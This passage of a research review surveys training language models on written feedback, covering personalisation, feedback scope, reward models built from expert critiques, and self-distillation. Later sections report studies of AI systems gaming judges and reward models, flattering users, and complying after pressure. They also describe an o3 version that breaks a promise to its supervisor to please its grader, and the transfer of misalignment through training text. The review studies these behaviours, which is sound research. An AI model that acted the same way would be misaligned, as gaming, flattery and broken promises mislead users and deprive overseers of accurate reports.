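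In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation by inviting back 530 participants whose preferences they had recorded two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The personalised model had learned from that participant's comparisons, not from critiques, through a version of DPO. Participants rated it 5.8 points above the original model on a 100-point scale. A model trained on everyone's comparisons scored 4.3 points above the original, so most of the benefit came from preferences that people shared.

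Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o simulate the same participants. Across all participants, it ranked the four models in the right order. When it held its own conversations, it picked an individual's favourite model only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A method that satisfies a simulated person may therefore work much less well for the person being simulated.

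Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, train a few adapters (small sets of added weights), each for a style of help such as warm or concise, instead of a new model for every user. Each adapter learns from a teacher, which is the unmodified model with a description of the style and feedback on the adapter's answer in its prompt. Training skips answers in which a critic finds nothing to improve. After training, a small classifier called a router chooses one adapter or a mixture for each request.

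A language model judged how well the answers fitted the requested style. This method won 61.7% of comparisons against prompting with the same style descriptions, counting a tie as half a win. It won 59.6% against adapters whose teacher was given the description but no feedback, so comments on particular answers helped beyond the description alone. Skipping satisfactory answers during training also helped, with a 61% win rate over training on all answers.

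Shen and colleagues had rewritten the test requests to state a preference, for example by adding "Keep it friendly and short, please!", which made routing easier. In a second experiment, simulated students showed whether they wanted explanations or questions only through their reactions to a tutor, and these reactions served as the feedback. The win rate over training without feedback was 56.2%. When students changed their preference partway through a lesson, the router usually adjusted after the next reply. The researchers warn that satisfying a simulated student is not evidence that a human would learn more.

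### Corrections applied too widely

When one user asked for an email draft to be more formal, the teacher lowered the probabilities of words such as "Hey" and "Quick". Kleine Buening and colleagues expect a model trained on this reply to write work emails more formally. That is useful if the user always wants formal emails, but the request may have concerned only one recipient, and SDPO's loss does not limit how far the change spreads.

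Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied this problem with instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The user still wants emojis in messages to friends. Their method, C3PO, builds three sets of prompts from one piece of feedback. For a request that Python coding questions get only code in reply, the sets look like this:

- **In scope:** "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
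- **Near scope:** "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- **Out of scope:** "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

GPT-4 writes the first two sets, and the third comes from an existing collection. The model answers every prompt without the feedback, then revises its in-scope answers to follow it. Training minimises

loss = DPO(in scope) + λ₁ · SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ · SFT(near scope)

The DPO term favours each revision over the original answer. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) terms train the model on its original answers, which keeps its behaviour the same where the feedback does not apply. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the SFT terms.

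The DPO term's implied reward is again a log-ratio, here of an answer's probability as a revision to its probability as an original. When β is 1, the optimal policy gives each answer the same probability as the model does when revising. A smaller β increases the change from the original answers. For example, if feedback raises the share of emails without emojis from 20% to 60%, the training target is 60% when β is 1 and 90% when β is 0.5.

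Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The table's middle column shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (the maximum is 1). The last column shows how much its behaviour changed elsewhere (0 is best).

| Method | Improvement where it applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
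| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on revisions | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on revisions only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO kept most of the improvement from prompting and removed most of the unwanted change. GPT-4 did much of the scoring, and current models are probably better at recognizing when an instruction in the prompt applies. The method also relies on feedback that specifies when it applies. If a user only said "Make it shorter", GPT-4 would have to guess which prompts belong in the first set.

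Li and colleagues compare each user's reply with the original request. The model splits the reply into separate points and sorts them into three groups. A "Fix" is something every valid answer needed, such as a correct fact or a length limit the user had already set. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as a kitchen analogy. "Null" covers everything that gives no reliable direction for the answer, such as a request for an unrelated poem. In the WildChat data, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

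Only the Fixes change the model's default behaviour, through self-distillation with an added penalty for drifting from the original model. A second adapter, trained on the Specs, reads a request and a draft answer and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 47.7% on AlpacaEval and 86.4% on IFEval, whereas plain SDPO lowered both scores. Training the default behaviour on Fixes and Specs together gave 44.6% and 82.9%, about the same as before training. This suggests that optional requests from past users make poor defaults for new ones.

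Liu and colleagues found a similar drawback with supervised fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to WildChat requests that had drawn complaints, with or without the complaint in its prompt, and trained Vicuna-7B on the results. Including the complaint raised Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its score on WildBench, a set of longer requests from real users, from 28.0 to 23.4. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow such requests less closely.

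### When users want the wrong thing

Feedback with the correct scope does not help if the user asks for something harmful. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request so that it would continue. *WildReward* describes users who complained when a model had rightly refused to answer a sensitive question.

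The effect of such a complaint under SDPO depends on how the model responds to pressure. If the teacher would still refuse after reading the complaint, the advantages stay small and the model keeps refusing. If the teacher would comply, training makes the model more likely to comply at once, including with people who never complained. A model that used to comply only after an argument can then start doing so by default. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit this deliberately over many conversations, since the method does not distinguish hostile replies from sincere ones.

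Flattery is harder to notice because users don't complain about it. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, preference fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic by half a point on a 10-point scale, and more likely to present themselves as friends. Among answers of the same length, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale. These models learned from comparisons, but people who reward flattery in their ratings may also reward it in their replies. Flattery from either the user or the model also led to more flattery from the other in the next turn. With simulated users, the model instead became less flattering after the user became more flattering, so a test with simulated users could miss the problem.

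SDPO can also train a model not to flatter, because the user's reply guides the training. In the personalisation experiments, one simulated user disliked opening praise such as "Good question", and the model learned to leave it out. This works only for users who object to flattery. For other users, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets each reply, much as a constitution guides a critic. They have not tested this, and the teacher would have to recognise flattery in an answer that the user liked.

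## A test of written feedback used to train a reward model

Users' replies are free, but many give no direction and some reward flattery. Expert comments are more reliable but much scarcer. Ye and Benton studied how to get more out of a limited number of expert comments on tasks that have no answer key. They used the comments to train and repeatedly correct a reward model, and the policy learned from that model's scores rather than from the comments directly.

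### The setup and the measure

A strong language model stood in for the human expert. A weaker model was both the policy and the starting point for the reward model, which Ye and Benton call the proxy.

In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an alignment research project and planned the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. In both tasks, the expert wrote a detailed critique, reasoned about what score to give, and then gave a score from 0 to 100. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

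To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 assessed answers, far more than human experts could provide. It raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Beyond that the policies began to collapse into repetitive output, so the researchers chose the stopping point by hand. They then measured every other method by the performance gap recovered:

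gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (best score − score before)

For stories, recovering 8% of the gap means gaining about 3 points, and recovering 80% means gaining about 31. The measure comes from research in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. In that research, as Anthropic explains it, 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model, while here 0 is the policy's performance before training.

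Opus, the expert, supplies both the feedback and the final scores, so recovering 100% means scoring as high with Opus as a policy trained directly on Opus's scores. The stories may not be the best Qwen3-8B could write, or the ones readers would like most.

### The loop

1. The current policy writes new answers, and the expert assesses them.
2. The researchers use these assessments to update the proxy, either by changing its prompt or by fine-tuning it.
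3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score highly with the proxy.
4. When the policy starts to over-optimise, training stops and the next round begins.

When the proxy learned through its prompt, the expert assessed 100 answers after every 50 training steps, and the researchers stopped training if the scores had clearly fallen. These checks mattered because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. Fine-tuned proxies stayed reliable for longer, so the researchers simply updated them every 250 to 800 steps.

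Most of the expert's work in the prompt-based version went into choosing prompts and monitoring the policy. The expert model wrote each rubric, a detailed grading guide, from only 10 assessed answers. To choose among 20 rubrics for stories, the researchers compared the proxy's scores with the expert's on 800 stories, then used the best three together.

They compared advantages, meaning how far each answer scores above or below the average for its prompt. If a small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, then

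change in expert score ≈ η · average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

where η is the size of the step. Suppose the expert gives two equally likely stories 60 and 40. If the proxy scores the first story 10 points higher than the second, its advantages are +5 and −5, the average product is 50, and the expert's score should rise. If the proxy prefers the second story by the same margin, the average is −50 and the score should fall.

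In practice, the formula was too optimistic. It often predicted gains while the expert's scores were falling, possibly because policies can suddenly become incoherent or start writing at great length. Agreement with the expert helped the researchers choose between similar proxies, but it could not replace checking the policy during training.

### Results

The table gives the share of the gap that each method recovered. The savings in brackets are relative to training directly on the expert's scores, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

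| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy given the expert's grading instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Task prompt rewritten from feedback, no proxy | 0% | 25% |
| Proxy given a rubric, updated in rounds | up to 35% (50 times fewer expert samples) | about 35% (30 times fewer) |
| Proxy given the same few graded examples for every task | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |
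| Proxy given graded examples for each task | about 35% | no improvement |
| Proxy given a rubric for each task | minimal | no improvement |
| Proxy fine-tuned on full assessments, most data | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% |
| Proxy fine-tuned on full assessments, least data | about 80% (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |
| Proxy fine-tuned with help from full assessments in its prompt | about 80% | – |
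| The same, with the expert's comments but no scores | about 80% | – |
| Proxy fine-tuned on scores only | over-optimised within 200 steps in every round | – |

Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better than changing its prompt. For research plans, updating the rubric did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. The difference between 39% and 35% is less than one point on the expert's scale, which is too small to count as a loss. Haiku 4.5 may already have judged plans much as Opus 4.5 did, in which case a rubric could add little.

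In both tasks, nearly all the gain from updating the rubric came in the first round. By then, the policy had learned to score highly under the proxy's criteria, and new instructions no longer corrected the proxy's judgement enough. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which also uses short fiction, adds a new criterion when the policy begins to overfit to the existing ones. Choosing answers on which the expert and the proxy disagreed, instead of random ones, did not improve Ye and Benton's proxies.

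Fine-tuning on few examples made the story proxy agree less with the expert than before, and the proxy needed thousands of assessments to recover and improve. The smallest story experiment started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 in each round, while the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000.

### Words compared with scores

The last three rows of the table are the best evidence for written feedback. In the two rows that reached 80%, the proxy's prompt included the expert's assessment of a story, and the proxy wrote its own. The researchers discarded any of the proxy's assessments that mentioned this extra information and fine-tuned the proxy on the rest. Removing the expert's scores made no difference, so the comments alone were enough to train the proxy to grade.

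The proxy that learned only from scores failed even though it had more than six times as many expert samples. But it also produced a score directly, while the others reasoned in words first. It may therefore have failed because it lacked critiques, reasoning, or both.

Two other studies separate these explanations by using graders that reason in words whether or not they learn from critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained graders to choose the better of two answers. A grader rewarded only for the right choice can make that choice for a bad reason. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. The researchers gave the grader an extra reward when its main arguments matched those of a human critic. For pairs without human critiques, they trained a separate model to predict this match.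 That model became less accurate as the grader changed unless they kept updating it.

They then trained the same policy with each grader. Four language models judged the results and preferred the policy whose grader had learned from critiques in 52% of comparisons and the other policy in 39%. The rest were ties. Human critiques thus improved the policy even when both graders could reason in words, although the judges were all language models and their margins varied widely.

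Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found a benefit in *EnGRICH*, but only when they used the critiques differently. They had 60,000 pairs of answers with preference labels, of which 12,000 also had human critiques. They trained a model on these critiques to list the points a good assessment should cover, then used it to write lists for the other pairs. With Gemma 3 12B as the grader, this method averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 67.4% for training on the labels alone. A policy trained with the better grader scored 42.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.5% for one trained with the other grader.

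In the same tests, however, Wang and colleagues' method reached 67.2%, no better than using labels alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the human critiques reached only 65.2%, and it made the smaller Qwen3-4B grader slightly worse than before training. Ye and Benton had more success with ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because their proxy graded only one kind of answer and kept receiving assessments of the policy's latest work.

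### The value of a reusable scorer

A reward model trained on an expert's feedback can score new answers without the expert assessing each one. In the smallest story experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 64 stories at each training step, so the proxy scored 32,000 stories in the 500 steps between updates, while the expert assessed only 1,500 for each update. A method such as SDPO, which needs a critique of every new answer, would use up 1,500 critiques in about 23 steps of that size. ILF would turn them into 1,500 revisions, which a model can train on more than once but which do not measure the quality of its new answers.

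Ye and Benton also used their proxies to train fresh copies of Qwen3-8B. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the one from the first round did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well near the start of training. After several hundred steps, the later proxies were more accurate because they incorporated the expert's assessments of stories written by policies that had learned to exploit an earlier proxy. This is good evidence that repeated feedback accumulates, though here it accumulates in the proxy rather than the policy.

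The stored judgement need not be a score, however. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) fine-tuned an open model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, on about 1,000 records of written human feedback. A model trained this way could critique new answers, and its critiques could guide revisions or self-distillation. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned proxies already wrote an assessment before each score, but reinforcement learning used only the score. The same proxies could have been used as critics, and comparing the two uses would show whether the policy benefits from the score itself or just from an inexpensive substitute for the expert.

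### What the experiments leave untested

Ye and Benton's experiments, including those in the appendices, never fine-tune the policy on revised answers or distil critiques into it. Their context distillation procedure trains only the proxy. The one method without a proxy is GEPA-style prompt rewriting, which was given hundreds to thousands of expert assessments. Prompt rewriting leaves the weights unchanged, so its weak results do not show that changing the weights requires a reward model.

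ILF's summarization experiments compared critiques with a reward model, but that model was trained on preference comparisons. A fair test would give every method the same expert critiques. It would train one group of policies on revisions, another by self-distillation, and a third by reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the critiques. The expert would then compare the results.

The savings Ye and Benton report are also less certain for feedback from human experts. A model that follows one set of grading instructions is probably more consistent than a group of people, and two of the models in the research-plan task come from the same company and may share standards. The study covers two tasks and two policies, with only one or two runs of each method. Differences between runs were small compared with the largest differences between methods, but the smaller differences in the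 table may not replicate.

Counting expert samples can also obscure how much work they take. A 50-fold reduction to about 3,000 samples implies that direct training on stories took about 150,000, so a 20-fold reduction would still require about 7,500. ILF's annotators needed about three minutes to critique a very short summary. At that rate, 7,500 critiques would take about 375 hours, and assessing a 1,000-word story or a research plan would take much longer. Scores alone would be quicker to collect, so a comparison that allowed each method the same amount of expert time would give the score-only method more samples.

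### Later comparisons

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested part of what is missing by training policies in different ways on the same expert annotations. Four models handled airline and retail requests and shopped in a simulated online store. The expert, Gemma 4 31B, marked each wrong action, explained the mistake and supplied a better action. Training only on the better actions resembles ILF. When the models also learned to write the explanation, their success rate was 8.4 points higher on average across eight combinations of model and task. One combination gained 27 points, and the other seven gained 5.6 on average.

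Training on explanations without the better actions also worked well, whereas FCP's model had become much worse when it learned only to predict critiques. Zeng and colleagues kept training on the actions the models had got right, which may have preserved the models' existing skills. Their expert could see reference solutions and grading criteria. Without this information, success on the airline and retail tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points for the three smaller models, so the gains depended heavily on well-informed critiques. A program could check success in all of these tasks, so a learned reward model is less necessary for them than for stories.

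*LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, provides the closest comparison for open-ended answers. It used the same feedback model and rubrics in two ways. As a judge, the model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for reinforcement learning. As a coach, it turned its assessment into general written advice for the teacher's prompt in self-distillation. Each cell gives the figure for the judge first, then the coach.

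| Policy | Feedback model | New WildChat requests | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Its own initial version | 79.2 / 80.0 | 37.3 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 80.4 / 80.7 | 38.2 / 37.4 | 19.2 / 22.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Its own initial version | 76.0 / 77.1 | 45.9 / 50.8 | 42.1 / 47.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | 76.8 / 78.2 | 44.7 / 48.5 | 40.3 / 46.2 |

The coach did better in 11 of these 12 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. GPT-4o graded all the results. The researchers averaged the three best checkpoints of each run, which somewhat inflates the absolute scores for both methods.

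They explain the advantage partly by how much information each kind of feedback can carry. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of text could in theory carry up to about 17,600, though the useful information in a critique is surely much smaller. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, the policy scored 67.7 on new WildChat requests with the judge and 68.6 with the coach. It scored 67.9 when the teacher's prompt contained the full critique instead of general advice, and 68.1 when the prompt contained only the rubric, with no comments on the answer. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from telling the teacher what a good answer needs. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) relies on this effect and needs no judge during training.

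When each round's trained policy became the teacher for the next round, Qwen3-8B's WildChat score rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but its accuracy on IFEval fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. Mixing in general prompts, with the original model as the teacher for those prompts, brought IFEval accuracy back up to 79.9%. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced SDPO and a related method on reasoning tasks and found weaker gains than the original results had suggested.

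The Microsoft experiments don't show whether the method would work when experts are scarce. Each run could need up to 180,000 assessments, one for each of eight answers to 7,500 prompts in three passes. That is about as many as Ye and Benton used when they trained directly on the expert's scores. A model acting as the critic can supply that many, and nobody needs to store its judgement for reuse. If human experts wrote only a few thousand critiques, self-distillation would run out of feedback early unless another model learned to write more.

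## Whether leaving out the reward model prevents gaming

Safety was another reason to train on critiques directly. In 2023, Scheurer, Chen and their colleagues argued that ILF might be less open to gaming than RLHF. Gaming means raising a score or satisfying a critic without doing what people wanted.

Part of their argument is that preference labels are ambiguous, so a model trained on them can learn the wrong reason for a choice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game learned to run to the right instead. A critic could have told the agent that the goal was to collect the coin.

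Scheurer and colleagues argue that RLHF lets a model earn its reward in any way it can find. This might lead to flattery or, in an extreme case, to a model hacking a data centre to set its own reward. ILF instead trains the model towards a particular revision at every step. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to predict good answers, while reinforcement learning teaches it to maximise a score. Scheurer and colleagues say ILF could be a viable alternative if prediction is safer, but they do not claim to know that it is.

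The point about ambiguity is weaker for ILF, because its training examples leave out the critique. If the coin is always at the right end of the level, an agent trained on corrected runs sees only runs that go right and reach the coin, so it could still learn to go right rather than to reach the coin. FCP and self-distillation avoid this problem by keeping the critique in a prompt during training. ILF's feedback was also mostly about outcomes, since people commented on finished summaries and programs, and a judge or unit tests then picked the revisions.

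Imitating good answers is also closer to maximising a score than it sounds. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes supervised fine-tuning on selected answers as maximising

Σ μ(y) · R(y) · log π(y)

over the answers with a positive reward R, where μ(y) is how often answer y occurs in the data. This is a reward-weighted objective, but it has an upper limit, which the policy reaches when it matches the selected answers. The limit keeps training stable and restricts how far a single round can go.

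### Two reservations

Scheurer and colleagues also had doubts about whether leaving out the reward model prevents gaming. One comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which considers how a very capable text predictor might respond to a request for something exceptional. As AI systems write more of the text on the web, the predictor may predict how an AI, possibly a malicious one, would continue a document. Asking for a less likely outcome increases this risk.

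Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% probability to a malicious AI having written any given document of some kind. If such an AI would meet a very high standard 50% of the time and people would meet it 1% of the time, then a document that meets the standard has a 34% probability of coming from the AI. Picking the best of five summaries is very far from this situation, but a loop used to seek research beyond human ability would be closer. Scheurer and colleagues suggest telling the reviser to write like a human and ranking the revisions by how human they seem, although the ranking would add another imperfect judge.

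Scheurer and colleagues also caution that people may be unable to judge a model's work, and that ILF may not be reliable for safety unless someone solves this problem. A critic who can't follow a proof or a large program will miss its faults, whether the feedback is a score or a written comment. AI assistants might help people write critiques.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation against a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for it in DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, which don't train a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

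As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When β was small, which let the policy move far, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. The win rates fitted the curve d(a − b·log d), the same form that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against a reward model. Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. A penalty on length did not solve the problem, so the models were not just learning to write longer summaries.

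DPO's loss does too little to constrain the probability of answers that nobody compared. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, one person prefers A, another prefers B, and nobody has seen C. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally probable, so a policy that almost always writes C can reach the same minimum as one that splits its probability between A and B.

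ILF's loss does not have this gap. It is lowest when the model writes the chosen revisions, so moving probability to an unseen answer raises the loss. The experiments show that a method without a reward model can over-optimise, but they do not show that ILF fails in the same way. They are more relevant to methods that use DPO to learn from critiques, such as C3PO, although C3PO also trains on ordinary answers, which should limit the drift.

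Researchers are still working on over-optimisation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the implicit reward not being normalised, and focuses on cases where the preferred and the rejected answer both become less probable. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a more robust variant of DPO but does not prove that it always prevents this drop in probability.

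Developers also can't rely on the implicit reward as a warning of gaming. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately the implicit reward predicted people's preferences and how good the models' summaries were.

### Gaming a judge without training a scorer

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that scores can rise without a matching gain in quality even in self-refinement, which changes no weights. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge gave each essay written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and the same model, acting as author, rewrote the essay. Three human annotators then graded each version by the same rubric, without seeing the others.

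With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without the conversation history, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. In the loop, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was statistically significant only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds.

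Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share blind spots and drift toward essays that exploit them. The separate grading does not fit this explanation well, because essays that exploited GPT-3.5's blind spots should have received inflated scores there too. GPT-3.5 may instead have raised its scores as judge because it could see that the author had followed its advice. In either case, anyone who used the judge's scores to decide when to stop would have kept revising for too long.

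Training can produce answers that fool other judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B solve school maths problems, judge its own answers without the correct solutions, and learn through DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. To keep accuracy low, Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the correct solutions as the reward instead, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the inflation was caused by using the judge as the reward, not by DPO.

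A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. The judges seem to have been grading how plausible an answer looked. When a judge had to commit to its own answer first, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so capable models have less room for this kind of gaming. For a model that was allowed to reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 9 points. This is reassuring for school maths, but for honesty or tact it is harder to know how many answers are wrong, and there is no single answer for a judge to commit to.

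Prompt revision is open to the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt optimiser whose judge favoured certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that such a change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system more precise at identifying defects. A reader could at least have spotted the stock passage, as with the name in GEPA's privacy prompt.

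### Learning to please the grader

These cases all involve flaws in a particular scorer. Reinforcement learning may also teach a more general habit of working out what the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's stated the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool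 and choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. For harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and the law changed little. This is good evidence about o3, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

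The result applies only partly to training without scores. Højmark and colleagues think that models develop the habit of tracking the grader because it earns reward on almost any task. The supervised half of Constitutional AI and ILF's fine-tuning step offer no such reward. But a feedback loop may start from a model that already has the habit, or use one as the critic or reviser.

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to try to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues made such a model to test their method. They instructed an open model to please the grader, kept the cases where its final action matched the grader's wishes, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and fine-tuned it on the result. When the grader and users preferred different styles of code, swapping their preferences changed how often the model used one style by 81 percentage points. The researchers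 suspect that such training teaches surface patterns rather than deep preferences. The unmodified model also leaned toward the grader before this training.

In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), fine-tuning a model on 605 examples of reward hacking, mixed with harmless data, raised its score on a 100-point hacking scale from 20.9 to 63.5. Leaving out 151 of the hacking examples made no difference, so a filter that catches a quarter of the bad examples may not reduce hacking.

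Training on correct answers can still make a model more inclined to hack. Azarbal and co-authors found this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, where every outcome had the right label but the answers were written under a different prompt from the one used in training. About half of the reasoning in the training data mentioned test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. ILF also trains on answers written under a different prompt, one that contains the critique. A revision can therefore be correct and still contain reasoning about how to satisfy the critic, though ILF's short summaries left little room for such reasoning.

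### What a reviser's text can pass on

A reviser's traits may spread to a model trained on its text, even when nothing in the text reveals them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also spread through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out those with negative associations.

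Revisions are closer to paraphrases than to lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A strict filter kept only faithful paraphrases. Compared with training on a neutral model's paraphrases, training another copy of the model on these made it choose the loved animal more often, by 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The effects for wolves and elephants were under 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The effect for dolphins was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins.

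Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested misalignment, a trait that matters more for safety. They trained a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give harmful answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the teacher's harmless-looking answers to ordinary requests. In the areas tested, the original model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, the teacher 83%, and the student 58%.

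With on-policy distillation, the student reached 67%, even though it wrote all the text itself. When the training prompts were maths problems, both figures were about 25%. In further tests, filtering out the student's misaligned answers before each update did not prevent the transfer. Distillation from an aligned teacher brought misaligned students nearly back to normal.

The owl-loving teacher got its trait from a prompt, and the teacher in self-distillation also has a critique in its prompt, though it has no separate history of harmful training. A critique meant to make one answer more reassuring could change the teacher's probabilities in ways that favour reassurance generally, and the student would learn from all of those probabilities.

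Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appears when researchers train adapters of a certain size and disappears when they train all of a model's weights. It also weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed. One model trained to prefer wolves named them in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% without it, close to the 9% before training. Askin and colleagues also trained adapters, so their results do not rule out that the effect depends on them.

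By contrast, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks and calls it general. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) adds that it occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights.

ILF may meet that condition, since the reviser and the model being trained were both versions of GPT-3. Scheurer and colleagues did not test for hidden traits. To guard against them, developers would have to test the reviser's own behaviour, because inspecting the revisions is not enough.

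### Where selection pressure remains

None of the loops in the table trains a reward model, but each still favours some answers over others.

| Loop | Who or what criticises | What is selected by a score | What decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | People | The best of five summaries, or programs that pass tests | A fixed number of rounds |
| Constitutional AI, supervised half | The model, using written principles | Nothing | Four passes |
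| Self-Refine | The model | Sometimes the answer to return | The model's own signal, or a limit |
| GEPA | A model that reflects on failures | Prompts | A budget, after which the best-scoring prompt wins |
| SDPO | Test results or users' replies | Nothing, unless successful answers serve as feedback | The developers, often guided by test scores |

A judge that picks revisions is the most obvious source of pressure toward gaming, and its effect grows over repeated rounds. If fine-tuning reproduced the chosen answers perfectly and the judge's standards never changed, picking the best of five in each of four rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of 625. The KL divergence from the starting model could then reach about 5.4, up from 0.8 after one round. These figures are only a rough guide, because real fine-tuning is less exact and new critiques change the answers in each round. KL divergence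 is also an imperfect measure of danger. Wahi points out that a small change can be harmful if an exploit is already close to the model's normal behaviour, and a large change can be harmless if the judge remains accurate.

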